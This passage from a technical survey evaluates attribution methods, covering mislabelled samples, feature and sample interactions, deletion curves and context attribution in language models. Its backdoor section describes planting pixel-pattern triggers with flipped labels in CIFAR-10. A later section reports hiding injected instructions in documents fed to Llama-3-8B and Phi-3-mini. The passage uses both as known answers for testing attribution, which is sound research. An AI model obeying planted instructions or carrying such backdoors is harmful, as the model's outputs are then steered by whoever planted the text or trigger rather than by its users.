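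The ground truth comes from the formulas and not from the trained network, which is the weakness that Zhang and colleagues describe. On the sparse and interaction tasks, the network fitted its noisy training labels perfectly, so it had memorized some of the noise and may have used irrelevant columns to do so. An attribution that gives those columns some credit could be faithful to the network and still score lower. AGOP-IxG filters out gradient directions that are weak across the training data, which may bring its attributions closer to the formulas and further from what the network does.

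### Finding mislabelled samples

To test training data attribution, testers usually plant wrong labels as the known answer. They corrupt some labels, train a model and rank the training samples by self-influence, the effect of each sample on the model's loss on that same sample. A mislabelled sample should rank high because the other samples give the model little help in predicting its wrong label. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class that a model trained on clean data rated most likely. This imitates real mistakes better than random flips do. Testers score the ranking by AUC or by recall, the share of the wrong labels found by a given point in the list.

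Methods that do well on these tests are often not the ones that do well on top-k removal. *f-INE* (2025) deliberately mislabelled 20% of a set of handwritten digits. The paper's own method and TracIn did almost equally well, while influence functions scored 3.83% lower and TRAK 13.85% lower. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), the best method was KNN-Shapley, which values each sample by its contribution to a nearest-neighbour classifier. Methods that retrain on many subsets did worst. They included datamodels, which had found far smaller sets of decisive images than rival methods in the removal experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. The 2024 paper attributes the poor results to inefficient sampling and training noise, so datamodels may have done badly for lack of computation.

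The two tests also check different claims, since self-influence concerns a sample's effect on itself, while top-k removal concerns its effect on the prediction for a different example. An influence function's self-influence score is $g_i^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$, and each gradient contains the factor $1-p$ mentioned earlier, with $p$ now the probability of the sample's label. All else being equal, a sample with $p = 0.05$ scores about 360 times as high as one with $p = 0.95$. Ranking samples by training loss would therefore find many of the same wrong labels, so a method's success should count as evidence of good attribution only if it beats that ranking.

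The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that finding wrong labels is the better test when the aim is to improve a dataset, since matching the result of retraining is only a means to that end. This is reasonable for data cleaning, but a developer who wants to know why a model made a particular prediction still needs the removal test.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found a more worrying disagreement when they computed attributions from untrained networks with random weights. With 10% of 1,000 labels flipped, TRAK, TracIn and influence functions still found wrong labels better than chance, while representer point selection was close to chance. In a top-k removal test with 500 training images, all four methods beat random deletion, even when their scores came from an untrained network. Such scores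 cannot reflect anything the network learned and may mostly pick out images that resemble the query, which is another reason to compare a method with a similarity ranking as well as with random deletion.

Even exact retraining can do well on one test and poorly on another. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, compared eight methods on 22 datasets, using removal, label changes and other tests. Leave-one-out retraining identified the single most influential sample, as it must by definition, but was poor at choosing a group to delete. Removing one sample often changed the trees' structure slightly, and those changes poorly predicted the effect of removing many samples. Methods that treated the structure as fixed chose better groups. Brophy and colleagues also warn that the samples that matter most when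 deleted may not be those that matter most when relabelled.

### Backdoors

A backdoor shows more directly which samples caused a prediction. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* planted one in CIFAR-10 by altering 1% of the training images, 50 from each class. Each altered image had a 3-by-3 pattern of black and white pixels added to its corner, with a different pattern for each original class, and its label changed to the next class, so cats were labeled as deer. The trained network gave almost every test image with a pattern the intended wrong label, while its accuracy on ordinary images didn't change.

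For each of 100 test images with a pattern, the correct answer is the 50 altered training images from the same original class. The table shows the share of these 50 that each method placed in its top 50, and the mean reciprocal rank of the first one it found. An image's reciprocal rank counts as zero if none of the 50 is in the top 100.

| Ranking | Share found | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
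| Random | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| RepSim | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| InfoLoss | 1.000 | 0.999 |

InfoLoss, one of the paper's own methods, scores each image by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without it. It did well on both this test and top-k removal. The other methods' results depend heavily on the test. TRAK was the strongest existing method in the CIFAR-10 removal test, ahead of RepSim, but here it found no more of the altered images than random guessing would, while RepSim found nearly all of them.

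This doesn't mean the removal test was wrong, because it used ordinary test images, while the backdoor test used images with a pattern. If the tester had deleted TRAK's top 50 for an image with the pattern, nearly all of the altered training images would have remained, and the backdoor would probably have survived. Deleting RepSim's top 50 would have removed almost all of the altered images. So a removal test on images with the pattern would probably have agreed with the planted answer. A method that passes on ordinary images may not find the cause of an unusual prediction.

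Redundancy may explain part of TRAK's failure, because the model learns the same rule from 50 altered images. Yu and colleagues created similar redundancy by repeating invented facts across 50 documents.

RepSim's success may not carry over to natural data either, because a pattern that controls the prediction is likely to dominate the internal representations that RepSim compares. Comparing the nine corner pixels would find every altered image without using the network. An ordinary photograph of a cat has no such mark linking it to the training images from which the network learned to recognize cats.

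## Why interactions mislead both kinds of test

Each backdoor in the previous section came from 50 altered images that taught the network the same rule. Deleting one of them would probably change nothing, while deleting all 50 would probably remove the backdoor. Scores for single images cannot capture both effects if we assume that a group's effect is the sum of its members' scores. The same problem arises with features, and the same algebra describes it.

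### Differences of differences

Let $v(S)$ be the model's output after a tester removes the set of items $S$. The items may be features, with or without retraining, or training samples. Removing item $a$ alone has the effect $\Delta_a = v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)$. The interaction between $a$ and $b$ is the effect of removing $a$ when $b$ is already gone, minus the effect of removing $a$ when $b$ is still there:

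$$\Delta_{ab} = \big[v(\{a,b\})-v(\{b\})\big]-\big[v(\{a\})-v(\varnothing)\big]$$

For a larger set $u$, the same pattern of alternating signs continues:

$$\Delta_u=\sum_{w\subseteq u}(-1)^{|u|-|w|}\,v(w)$$

Adding up $\Delta_u$ over every subset of $S$, including the empty one, gives back $v(S)$ exactly.

The sign of an interaction depends on how the items work together. The table shows the outputs of three small models. The first outputs 1 if at least one of two items is present, so the items are redundant. The second outputs 1 only if both are present. The third solves an exclusive-or problem, outputting 1 when two columns have equal values. Both columns start at 1, so overwriting one with the baseline value of 0 makes them unequal, and overwriting both makes them equal again.

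| | Redundant | Both needed | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, nothing removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output without a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output without b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output without both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Shapley value of each item | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When two items are redundant, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score 0 even though the output depends entirely on the pair. When the model needs both items, removing either one scores −1, so the scores add up to −2, twice the effect of removing both together.

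Shapley values average over both orders of removal, which splits the interaction equally between the two items. They are nonzero for the redundant pair, but they are the same for the first two models, so someone who saw only these values couldn't tell whether removing one item would change the output. They are zero in the exclusive-or model, although removing either column alone reverses the answer.

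Interactions also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a logistic regression gives a loan applicant log-odds of 6 for repayment, and two columns contribute 4 each. On the log-odds scale the effects add, so there is no interaction. On the probability scale, deleting one column lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.881, and deleting both lowers it to 0.119, which is an interaction of about −0.64. The columns look largely redundant only because the probability curve is flat near 1.

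### What the area under the curve measures

Hama and colleagues worked out how interactions affect deletion and insertion scores. They take the area under the curve to be the sum of the outputs at every step, which differs from the trapezoid rule only by an amount that is the same for every order. Number the $n$ items in the order of removal, and let $\lceil u\rceil$ be the position of the last member of $u$. Their theorem is

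$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} v(\{1,\dots,j\})=\sum_{u}\big(n-\lceil u\rceil+1\big)\,\Delta_u$$

An interaction contributes to $v(S)$ only if $S$ contains all its members. It therefore counts toward the curve from the step when the tester removes its last member until the end. The earlier that step comes, the more weight the interaction gets.

The example has three features. Removing each feature alone raises the output by 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and the first two have an interaction of −1.5. An order scores higher the faster it raises the output, so a larger area is better. The table omits the constant starting value.

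| Order | After one | After two | After three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which rank the features 1, 2, 3, but the order 1, 3, 2 scores higher. The Shapley value of feature 2 averages an effect of 2 when it goes before feature 1 and 0.5 when it goes after. On a curve that starts with feature 1, feature 2 adds only 0.5 at the next step, while feature 3 adds 1. The same reversal occurs for any interaction between −1 and −2, but it cannot occur with only two features.

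Deletion tests, where a smaller area is better, can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose features a and b add 1 to the output only when both are present, while c adds 0.2 on its own. Deleting b alone lowers the output five times as much as deleting c alone. Yet the order a, b, c has an area of 1.6, while a, c, b has an area of 1.4, because deleting b has no effect once a is gone. The ranking that puts the two most important features first therefore gets the worse score.

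Hama and colleagues don't regard either measure as mistaken. A Shapley value averages over many possible removals of a feature, whereas a deletion curve uses just one, so the two measure different things. A small lead on a deletion curve is therefore weak evidence that one attribution method is more faithful than another.

### When the Shapley order is best

The conflict disappears if the output is an increasing function of a sum with one term per feature. Logistic regression has this form, even though its probabilities contain interactions of every order. If removing feature $i$ raises the sum more than removing feature $j$, then replacing $j$ with $i$ in any set of removed features raises the output, so $i$ also has the larger Shapley value. Therefore, for every $k$, removing the $k$ features with the largest Shapley values gives the highest output that any $k$ removals can give.

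Hama and colleagues show that integrated gradients also find this order if the increasing function is differentiable. Neural networks generally don't have this form, since they can learn problems such as exclusive-or. Their best order on the curve may therefore differ from the Shapley order.

### Random order is not always zero

In a regression, neither end of the curve need be near zero. Hama and colleagues therefore measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends. Without interactions, a random order averages zero on this score. With them, the average is

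$$\frac{n+1}{2}\sum_{|u|\ge 1}\frac{1-|u|}{1+|u|}\,\Delta_u$$

Pairs shift the average because their last member tends to come late. With three features, a single feature comes at position 2 on average, but the later member of a pair comes at position 2.67. The negative interaction in the example therefore tends to arrive late, which leaves the average curve higher than the line. The area under the line is 9, and the average area across the six possible orders is 10. The Shapley order's score of 2 above the line is less impressive given that a random order averages 1 above it.

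The same bias appeared in the electron collision data. When Hama and colleagues paired collisions at random and replaced the features of one with those of the other, random orders averaged 3.8 on insertion and −3.8 on deletion. Kernel SHAP scored 30.4 and 11.8, so its lead over random order was 26.6 on insertion and 15.6 on deletion. About 40% of the gap between its two scores came from the bias. Adding the insertion and deletion scores removes the bias, because a random order averages zero on the sum regardless of the interactions.

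Some interactions between features may exist only on impossible inputs. For one randomly chosen pair of collisions, the insertion score exceeded 150 while the deletion score was near zero. Hama and colleagues traced this to the network's extreme output for an artificial mixture of the two collisions. The attribution methods had correctly identified the features responsible, but a physicist would learn little from an interaction between values that never occur together.

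### Duplicate training samples

Deleting training samples doesn't create artificial inputs, but interactions are just as common. A nearest-neighbour classifier, in its simplest form, gives each query the label of the closest training sample. Suppose the two closest samples to a query are identical and labelled "cat", and the next closest is labelled "dog". Deleting one copy leaves the prediction unchanged, but deleting both changes it to "dog". This is the redundant pair from the table, with an interaction of −1.

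Leave-one-out scores are zero for both copies, so a top-k removal test based on those scores gives them no priority for deletion. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives an example in which only three training points have non-zero leave-one-out values.

*Data Shapley* (2019) rejects leave-one-out as a fair way to value data and uses Shapley values instead, which would give each copy half the credit. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels to classifiers trained on random halves of the data. When one copy is missing from such a half, the other is missing too about half the time, so a linear datamodel would also give each copy in the example a weight of about half the joint effect. This may be one reason datamodels found much smaller sets of decisive images than the other methods did. Each of the 300,000 classifiers took about 17 seconds to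 train on one A100 graphics processor, or roughly 59 days of processor time in total, but the same classifiers were used for every query.

### Predicting the effect of a group

Whether interactions make additive scores inaccurate depends on the groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared summed influence scores with the measured effects of removing each group and retraining. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training samples. To make the task hard, they chose related samples, such as those that shared a feature value or formed a cluster. To their surprise, predicted and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small.

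Part of this correlation may come from the hundredfold range of group sizes. Larger groups tend to have larger effects, so a method could rank many groups correctly just by counting samples. When Koh and colleagues grouped MultiNLI examples by the crowd worker who wrote them, the correlations were lower, between 0.77 and 0.86. They also constructed artificial data on which the influence score had the opposite sign to a much more accurate approximation, so a good correlation is not guaranteed.

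Linear regression shows where the underestimates come from. A sample's leverage $h$ measures how strongly its own label pulls the model's prediction for that sample, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, the exact effect of deleting all $c$ copies of a sample, divided by the effect of deleting one, is

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}$$

For two copies with a leverage of 0.01 each, this ratio is 2.02, so adding up the separate effects works well. With a leverage of 0.4 each, it is 6. After the first deletion, the remaining copy still keeps the fitted line near the same point, and the line can move away only after the second deletion.

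An influence function underestimates the effect of each single deletion by a factor of $1/(1-h)$, or 1.67 here, because it does not account for the change in the Hessian when a sample is removed. It also leaves out the interaction between the two copies, which contributes another factor of 3, so its total for deleting both is a fifth of the true effect.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the first error. For logistic regression and similar models, they divide each sample's influence score by $1-h$, where $h$ is a generalized form of leverage, and then add up the results as before. They tested logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, deleting groups of up to 5% of the training samples. The rescaled scores predicted the effects much better than the ordinary ones on every dataset. On pictures of cats and dogs, the ordinary scores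 ranked the groups in the wrong order.

Their work also helps explain the high correlations that Koh and colleagues found. If most samples need about the same correction, the ordinary scores are too small by a nearly constant factor, so the groups stay in the same order. The correction matters most when a model is weakly regularized and has many parameters relative to its number of samples.

However, rescaling doesn't account for interactions. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove an error bound that grows with the square of the number of deleted samples, much as the number of pairs does. The bound requires different samples to affect the model in nearly perpendicular directions, and identical samples violate this condition as badly as possible. For the two copies with a leverage of 0.4, the rescaled scores still add up to only a third of the true effect.

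### Searching for the most influential group

Top-k removal uses the scores to choose which group to delete, so good predictions for given groups are not enough. Hu and colleagues prove that this choice can fail in linear regression even when the score of every single sample is exact. In one example, two samples have the largest separate effects, but deleting another pair with higher leverage changes the prediction more. In a second example, the two samples with the largest effects partly cancel each other out, so deleting both of them changes the prediction less than deleting just one.

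When samples interact, a top-k removal test can give a poor result for a method that scores every individual sample perfectly. If the prediction doesn't flip, the tester cannot tell from this alone whether the scores were wrong, the interactions were strong, or the prediction was robust.

Hu and colleagues study an adaptive remedy, which deletes the highest-scoring sample, refits the model, rescores the remaining samples and repeats. They prove that when two samples partly cancel out, this method finds the best pair to delete, provided that the pair includes the sample with the largest individual effect. In experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, it beat a single fixed ranking at every group size they tried.

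The method does not solve the problem of duplicates, because it has to find one of them first. In the nearest-neighbour example, once the tester deletes one "cat" sample, the score of the other changes from 0 to −1. But the original scores give the tester no reason to delete either copy first, and the method cannot undo a bad first choice.

Re-ranking also takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues averaged their neural network's results over five training runs. Choosing 100 samples one at a time with full retraining would therefore take 500 runs for a single query, whereas a fixed ranking needs only five runs to produce the scores. Hu and colleagues used approximations to reduce the computation. Deleting samples in batches would also reduce it, but would miss interactions within each batch.

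*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* re-ranks samples without retraining. It approximates the network with a simpler statistical model built on compressed gradients, and updates the scores after each choice with a small matrix calculation. The main preparation is one pass over the training data, which takes about as much computation as one epoch of training.

The paper offers two scores that treat duplicates in opposite ways. Under InfoLoss, the score from the backdoor test, a second copy becomes more important once the first is removed, as a removal test requires. InfoGain measures how much the chosen samples would reduce uncertainty on their own, so a second copy scores lower once the first has been chosen, because it adds little.

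The results fit this difference. InfoGain found 97.4% of the altered images in the backdoor test, slightly fewer than InfoLoss. When choosing 500 CIFAR-10 images to train a new classifier, InfoGain beat random selection by 4.5 percentage points and did markedly better than InfoLoss. Re-ranking to avoid similar samples helps in deciding what to keep, but it can hide a redundant group from a tester who needs to delete all of it.

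### Scoring the interactions themselves

Another approach is to estimate interactions directly. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term to the usual sum:

$$f(\theta_{-S})-f(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S$$

Here $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test set, and $H_f$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The vector $u_S$ is the sum of $H^{-1}g_i$, the parameter shift from the influence formula, over the deleted samples. The second term is a sum over pairs of these samples. In a typical classifier, a pair of similar samples contributes a positive amount if their labels match and a negative amount if they differ.

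Heo and colleagues tested the formula by deleting groups of similar samples and retraining, for six combinations of dataset and model. On MNIST, the usual sum correlated well with the actual effects, but in the harder cases it barely correlated at all. Adding the second term improved the rank correlation in all six combinations, by as much as 0.67. They deliberately chose difficult groups, which may explain why the usual sum did so much worse than in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

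They also used the formula to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of about 270,000 examples. The average score across the tasks was 66.85 with the pairwise term, 63.00 with random examples and 57.31 with the usual influence scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 19.35% with the usual influence scores and 46.75% with random selection. High-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so scoring each one separately produces a repetitive training set.

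The formula accounts for the curvature of the quantity of interest but still leaves out one source of interactions, because it simply adds up the parameter shifts of different samples. In the linear regression with two copies, the prediction is linear in the parameters, so $H_f$ is zero and the second term vanishes. The formula would give the same answer as the ordinary influence function, a fifth of the true effect. An earlier correction adjusts the parameter shifts, but when Heo and colleagues added it to their formula, the results barely changed or became substantially worse.

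Checking every interaction separately is impractical because a training set of 50,000 samples has about 1.25 billion pairs, before counting larger groups. When a large group of features interacts in a language model, its smaller subgroups usually do too, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) uses this pattern to reduce the search. The method hides random sets of features, fits boosted decision trees to the resulting outputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. It reproduced the outputs 20% more faithfully than scores for single features, and the features it selected had over 20% more influence on the output. Butler also applied the method to CIFAR-10 training samples.

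The shortcut could miss the interaction in a model that computes the exclusive-or of two columns. Removing one column lowers the output by 1 if the other is intact and raises it by 1 if the other has already been removed. These effects average to zero, so the search cannot detect from either column alone that the pair matters.

### Averages and groups

Unless the tester samples the orders, averaging over all of them takes no less work than listing every interaction. For the 16 features of the collision data, Hama and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values from 65,536 runs of the network per prediction. The 38 columns of their housing data would have required about 275 billion runs, so they used 120,000 samples instead. For training data, the tester would have to retrain the model to evaluate each new subset. Even exact averages would not distinguish the redundant pair from the pair that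 the model needs in full.

Removing items in groups deals with that confusion. A tester who suspects that two items are redundant can delete each one alone, then both together, and compare the outputs with the original to calculate the interaction. With retraining, this takes three new models, or three new sets of models if the tester averages over random seeds. Near-duplicate images, records from the same patient and columns calculated from one another are obvious candidates for group removal.

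Deleting a group of samples together works well when someone can name the group in advance. Koh and colleagues could group text by author because the dataset recorded who wrote each example. An image classifier may instead rely on a group that the dataset doesn't label and whose members don't look alike. Deleting those members one at a time may not reveal that the group exists.

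## Deleting features and deleting samples in the same system

The formulas for interactions apply to features and samples alike because they need only $v(S)$, the output after a tester removes a set of items. In *Towards Unified Attribution*, Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that most attribution methods share a few techniques, whatever they score. They include component attribution, which scores internal parts of a network, such as single neurons. Many methods have counterparts of the other kinds:

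| Technique | Features | Training samples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one item at a time | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing |
| Average over many removals | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Fit a linear model to random removals | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |
| Add up effects along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |

Researchers do adapt methods for studying training samples to study input features. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) applies an adapted training data attribution algorithm to the passages in a prompt. *ExPLAIND* rewrites a trained network as a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing an input with the training samples, and uses this form to study the network's components, training data and training steps together.

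The same mathematics applies, but the tests measure $v(S)$ in different ways. Overwriting a feature takes only one forward pass (a single run of the network) through a fixed model, whereas deleting a training sample requires training a new model, which also differs from the old one because of training noise. Zhang and colleagues list inconsistent results between runs as a challenge for all three kinds of attribution, but retraining can make the problem much worse for training samples, as it did on CIFAR-10.

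This difference narrows when a model takes its samples as part of the input.

### Sentences in a prompt

Language models often answer questions from documents that a search system has put in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores each sentence of these documents for its effect on a statement in the answer. The same approach works for prompts that teach a task through worked examples. Each example is both a training sample and part of the input, so a tester can delete it without retraining.

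ContextCite deletes each sentence with probability one half, runs the model on what remains and records the probability $f(v)$ of the original statement. After 32 such runs, it fits a linear model to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is still in the prompt and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. The fit penalizes non-zero weights because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, two were mainly responsible, and 32 deletions were enough to find them. In theory, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

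Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarize. They used top-k removal, with k set to 1, 3 and 5, and the LDS, which is the correlation between predicted and measured changes over random subsets. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. When k is 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it directly measures the effect of deleting each sentence. But it needs a run for every sentence, about 166 for an average article in one of the datasets.

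The LDS comparison favours ContextCite because its weights are fitted to the effects of random deletions and then tested on more random deletions, while attention and text similarity are not fitted to deletions. The result is still good evidence that ContextCite's weights predict the effects of deletions, and it is free of training noise because every run uses the same model.

Redundancy remains a problem. Suppose five sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds fall by 8 only when all five are deleted. Deleting one matters only if the other four are also missing, which happens in one of 16 random deletions on average. Even with unlimited deletions and no penalty, the linear fit would give each sentence a weight of 0.5 and predict a fall of 2.5 for deleting all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail in such cases and suggest holding back a few deletions to check the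 fit. The trees that Butler fits to random deletions can represent this kind of interaction, unlike a linear model.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If a text introduces John and then Charlie, and continues with "He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### Planted instructions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They hid an instruction in a document and kept the cases in which it changed the model's response. ContextCite ranked the instruction first in 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks written by a search algorithm.

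In one case counted as a failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester's self-immolation above the planted text, which was assumed to be the cause. The model also refused without the planted text, so ContextCite's attribution was probably right.

### Cheaper methods

ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this by learning from deletions once per language model. Its method, AT2, gives each attention head (a unit that controls how much the model draws on each earlier word) a coefficient for how well its attention predicts the effect of deletions. Learning the coefficients takes 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the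 time of one pass, so AT2 uses less computation than ContextCite after about 2,000 answers.

AT2 did about as well as a separate linear model fitted to many deletions for each answer, on both the LDS and the drop after deleting the top five items. A plain average of the attention heads did much worse on some models. AT2 also worked when the items were parts of the reasoning a model wrote before its final answer.

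*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) includes a random-removal control. In one comparison, deleting the top three segments lowered the log-probability of the response by 0.917 for the paper's own method, 0.879 for SHAP and 0.802 for ContextCite, compared with 0.107 for random segments. All three rankings clearly contain information about the model, and their results differ much less from each other than from random deletion.

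### Answers the model already knows

A language model may answer from what it learned in training even when the prompt contains the same answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by replacing a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. A model that repeats the false date is using the passages, and one that still gives the original date is using its memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. The four larger models included citations in these answers about as often as in the others.

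They then checked whether deletion could identify which answers came from memory. Leave-one-out scores for the passages had an AUC between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. One likely reason is that the model's memory acts as a duplicate that the tester cannot delete. If the model knows a date that is also in the prompt, it can still give the date after the passage is deleted, whichever copy it used before. Replacing the date in the passage makes the two copies differ, so the answer shows which one the model used.

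Replacement also has a baseline problem. One model gave 4.6% of its answers from memory when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. An implausible date may make the model rely more on its memory, so the test can change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to get the distinction from leave-one-out scores. It discards negative scores, converts the rest to shares of their total, and counts a segment as used if its share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of segments. The shares add up to 1, so at least one must reach this threshold. The rule therefore counts at least one segment as used whenever any deletion lowers the answer's probability, however slightly, even if the answer came almost entirely from memory.

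### Tables as input

TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on about 10 million artificial tables. A user gives it a labelled table and the rows to predict, and it returns the predictions in one forward pass. It uses the labelled rows as a language model uses worked examples in a prompt, without changing its parameters.

Retraining tests take little compute with TabPFN because the network's weights stay the same. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) calculate LOCO by deleting a column from both the labelled table and the rows to predict, then running the network again. For leave-one-out, they delete one labelled row instead. Neither test needs a baseline value.

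Testing the model still differs from testing the data. In the small table from the first section, a tester could overwrite column a only in the rows to predict, which would show whether the current predictions use it. If the tester also deleted column a from the labelled table, TabPFN could work out a new rule from column b. The parameters stay fixed in both cases, but the rule that connects a row to its prediction can change in the second.

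Rundel and colleagues compared two ways of leaving out columns when estimating Shapley values, using three datasets with six features each. The first keeps the full labelled table and uses other rows to fill in the missing values in the row being predicted. The second, which they call exact retraining, deletes the columns from both the table and that row. Exact retraining almost always came closer to the full Shapley values for the same amount of computation.

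However, they define Shapley values in terms of a learner retrained on each set of columns. Filling in values approximates this poorly, but it is a reasonable way to find out what the current rule uses, as in Chen and colleagues' loan example. The experiment therefore doesn't show that exact retraining is better for every purpose.

They also used row scores to choose which rows of a large table to give TabPFN. They ran it on about 9,200 random subsets of 3,072 rows, estimated each row's contribution and kept the best 512. Compared with 512 random rows, this raised the AUC by 0.57, 1.52 and 3.3% on three datasets. This method would be infeasible if every subset needed a training run.

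### Faster row scores

Later models of this kind accept larger tables, for which even one forward pass per row is slow. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the row scores from a single pass. It fits a linear model to the network's internal representations of all the rows, then applies influence functions to that linear model.

This leaves out part of the effect of a deletion, because removing a row also changes the network's representations of all the other rows, each of which depends on the whole table. Benihaddadene and colleagues treat the representations as fixed and report that they change by only about 0.5% when one of 4,096 rows is missing. The approximation should be worse for much smaller tables or when large groups of rows are deleted.

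They checked it against exhaustive leave-one-out on 38 datasets. For self-influence, a row's effect on the prediction of its own label, the rank correlation averaged 0.79 for the model TabDPT and 0.67 for the model TabICLv2. On TabICLv2, the correlation was only 0.33 when they scored rows by their average effect on other predictions, which is the score they use to decide which rows to delete.

Deleting rows still improved accuracy when Benihaddadene and colleagues ranked them with TabICLv2, removed the worst half and gave the rest to TabPFN-3. Balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, rose from 59.0% to 64.4%, whereas deleting a random half lowered it to 56.6%. Much of the gain presumably came from removing wrong labels that the researchers had planted in the tables. Because a different model ranked the rows, the result is better evidence about the quality of the rows than about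 what TabPFN-3 relied on.

### Combining both kinds of attribution

Sometimes a feature matters because of the training samples that contain it. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, look for words or patterns that predict the label in the training data but shouldn't matter for the task. If $I(z_t,x_i,y_i)$ is the influence of a training text $x_i$ with label $y_i$ on the prediction for a test text $z_t$, one version of their method calculates

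$$\nabla_{x_i}\, I(z_t,x_i,y_i)$$

This gradient shows which words in the training text give it its influence. They applied such combinations to BERT classifiers, along with feature attribution and sample attribution alone:

| Artifact | Features alone | Samples alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number ratings in film reviews | Found | Missed | Found |
| Words shared by premise and hypothesis | Missed | Found | Found |
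| Punctuation and common words in tweets | Found | Missed | Found |
| Form of a yes-or-no question | Missed | Found | Found |

When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, feature attribution can only highlight all of those words, so it cannot reveal shared words. Sample attribution returns whole texts, and the reader has to work out what they have in common. For the tweets, the researchers looked through the influential samples and saw nothing unusual.

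The results of the combined method depend heavily on which of its many versions a developer picks. Across versions, the rating was among the top five words in 48% to 99% of the film reviews that contained one. With integrated gradients alone, it was among the top five in 78%.

### Checking the artifacts

Pezeshkpour and colleagues verified the artifacts by changing the test texts. Deleting the ratings flipped 9% of the predictions, but inverting them, so that 1 became 9, flipped 34%. The rest of a review usually expresses the same opinion as the rating, so deletion alone understates the classifier's reliance on ratings. The same problem arises when a fact is in a language model's input and the model also learned it during training.

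The classifier had to detect hate speech and offensive language in the tweets. Masking an exclamation mark flipped 7.6% of the predictions and masking "you" flipped 13.6%, compared with 1.8% for masking a random word. This is reasonable evidence that the classifier uses exclamation marks and "you".

The evidence about questions is weaker. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reworded questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" Asking whether X and Y are the same flipped 10% of predictions, although the answer should stay the same. Asking whether X is different from Y should always change the answer, but it flipped only 23%. They suggest that the classifier may use the question's form but not its meaning. The 23% would also fit a classifier that makes little use of the question.

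They also planted artifacts in film reviews, for example by inserting one of six neutral adjectives into positive training reviews, and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified 3.7% of the artifacts with sample attribution, 31.6% with feature attribution and 47.0% with both combined. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, but sample attribution alone clearly failed.

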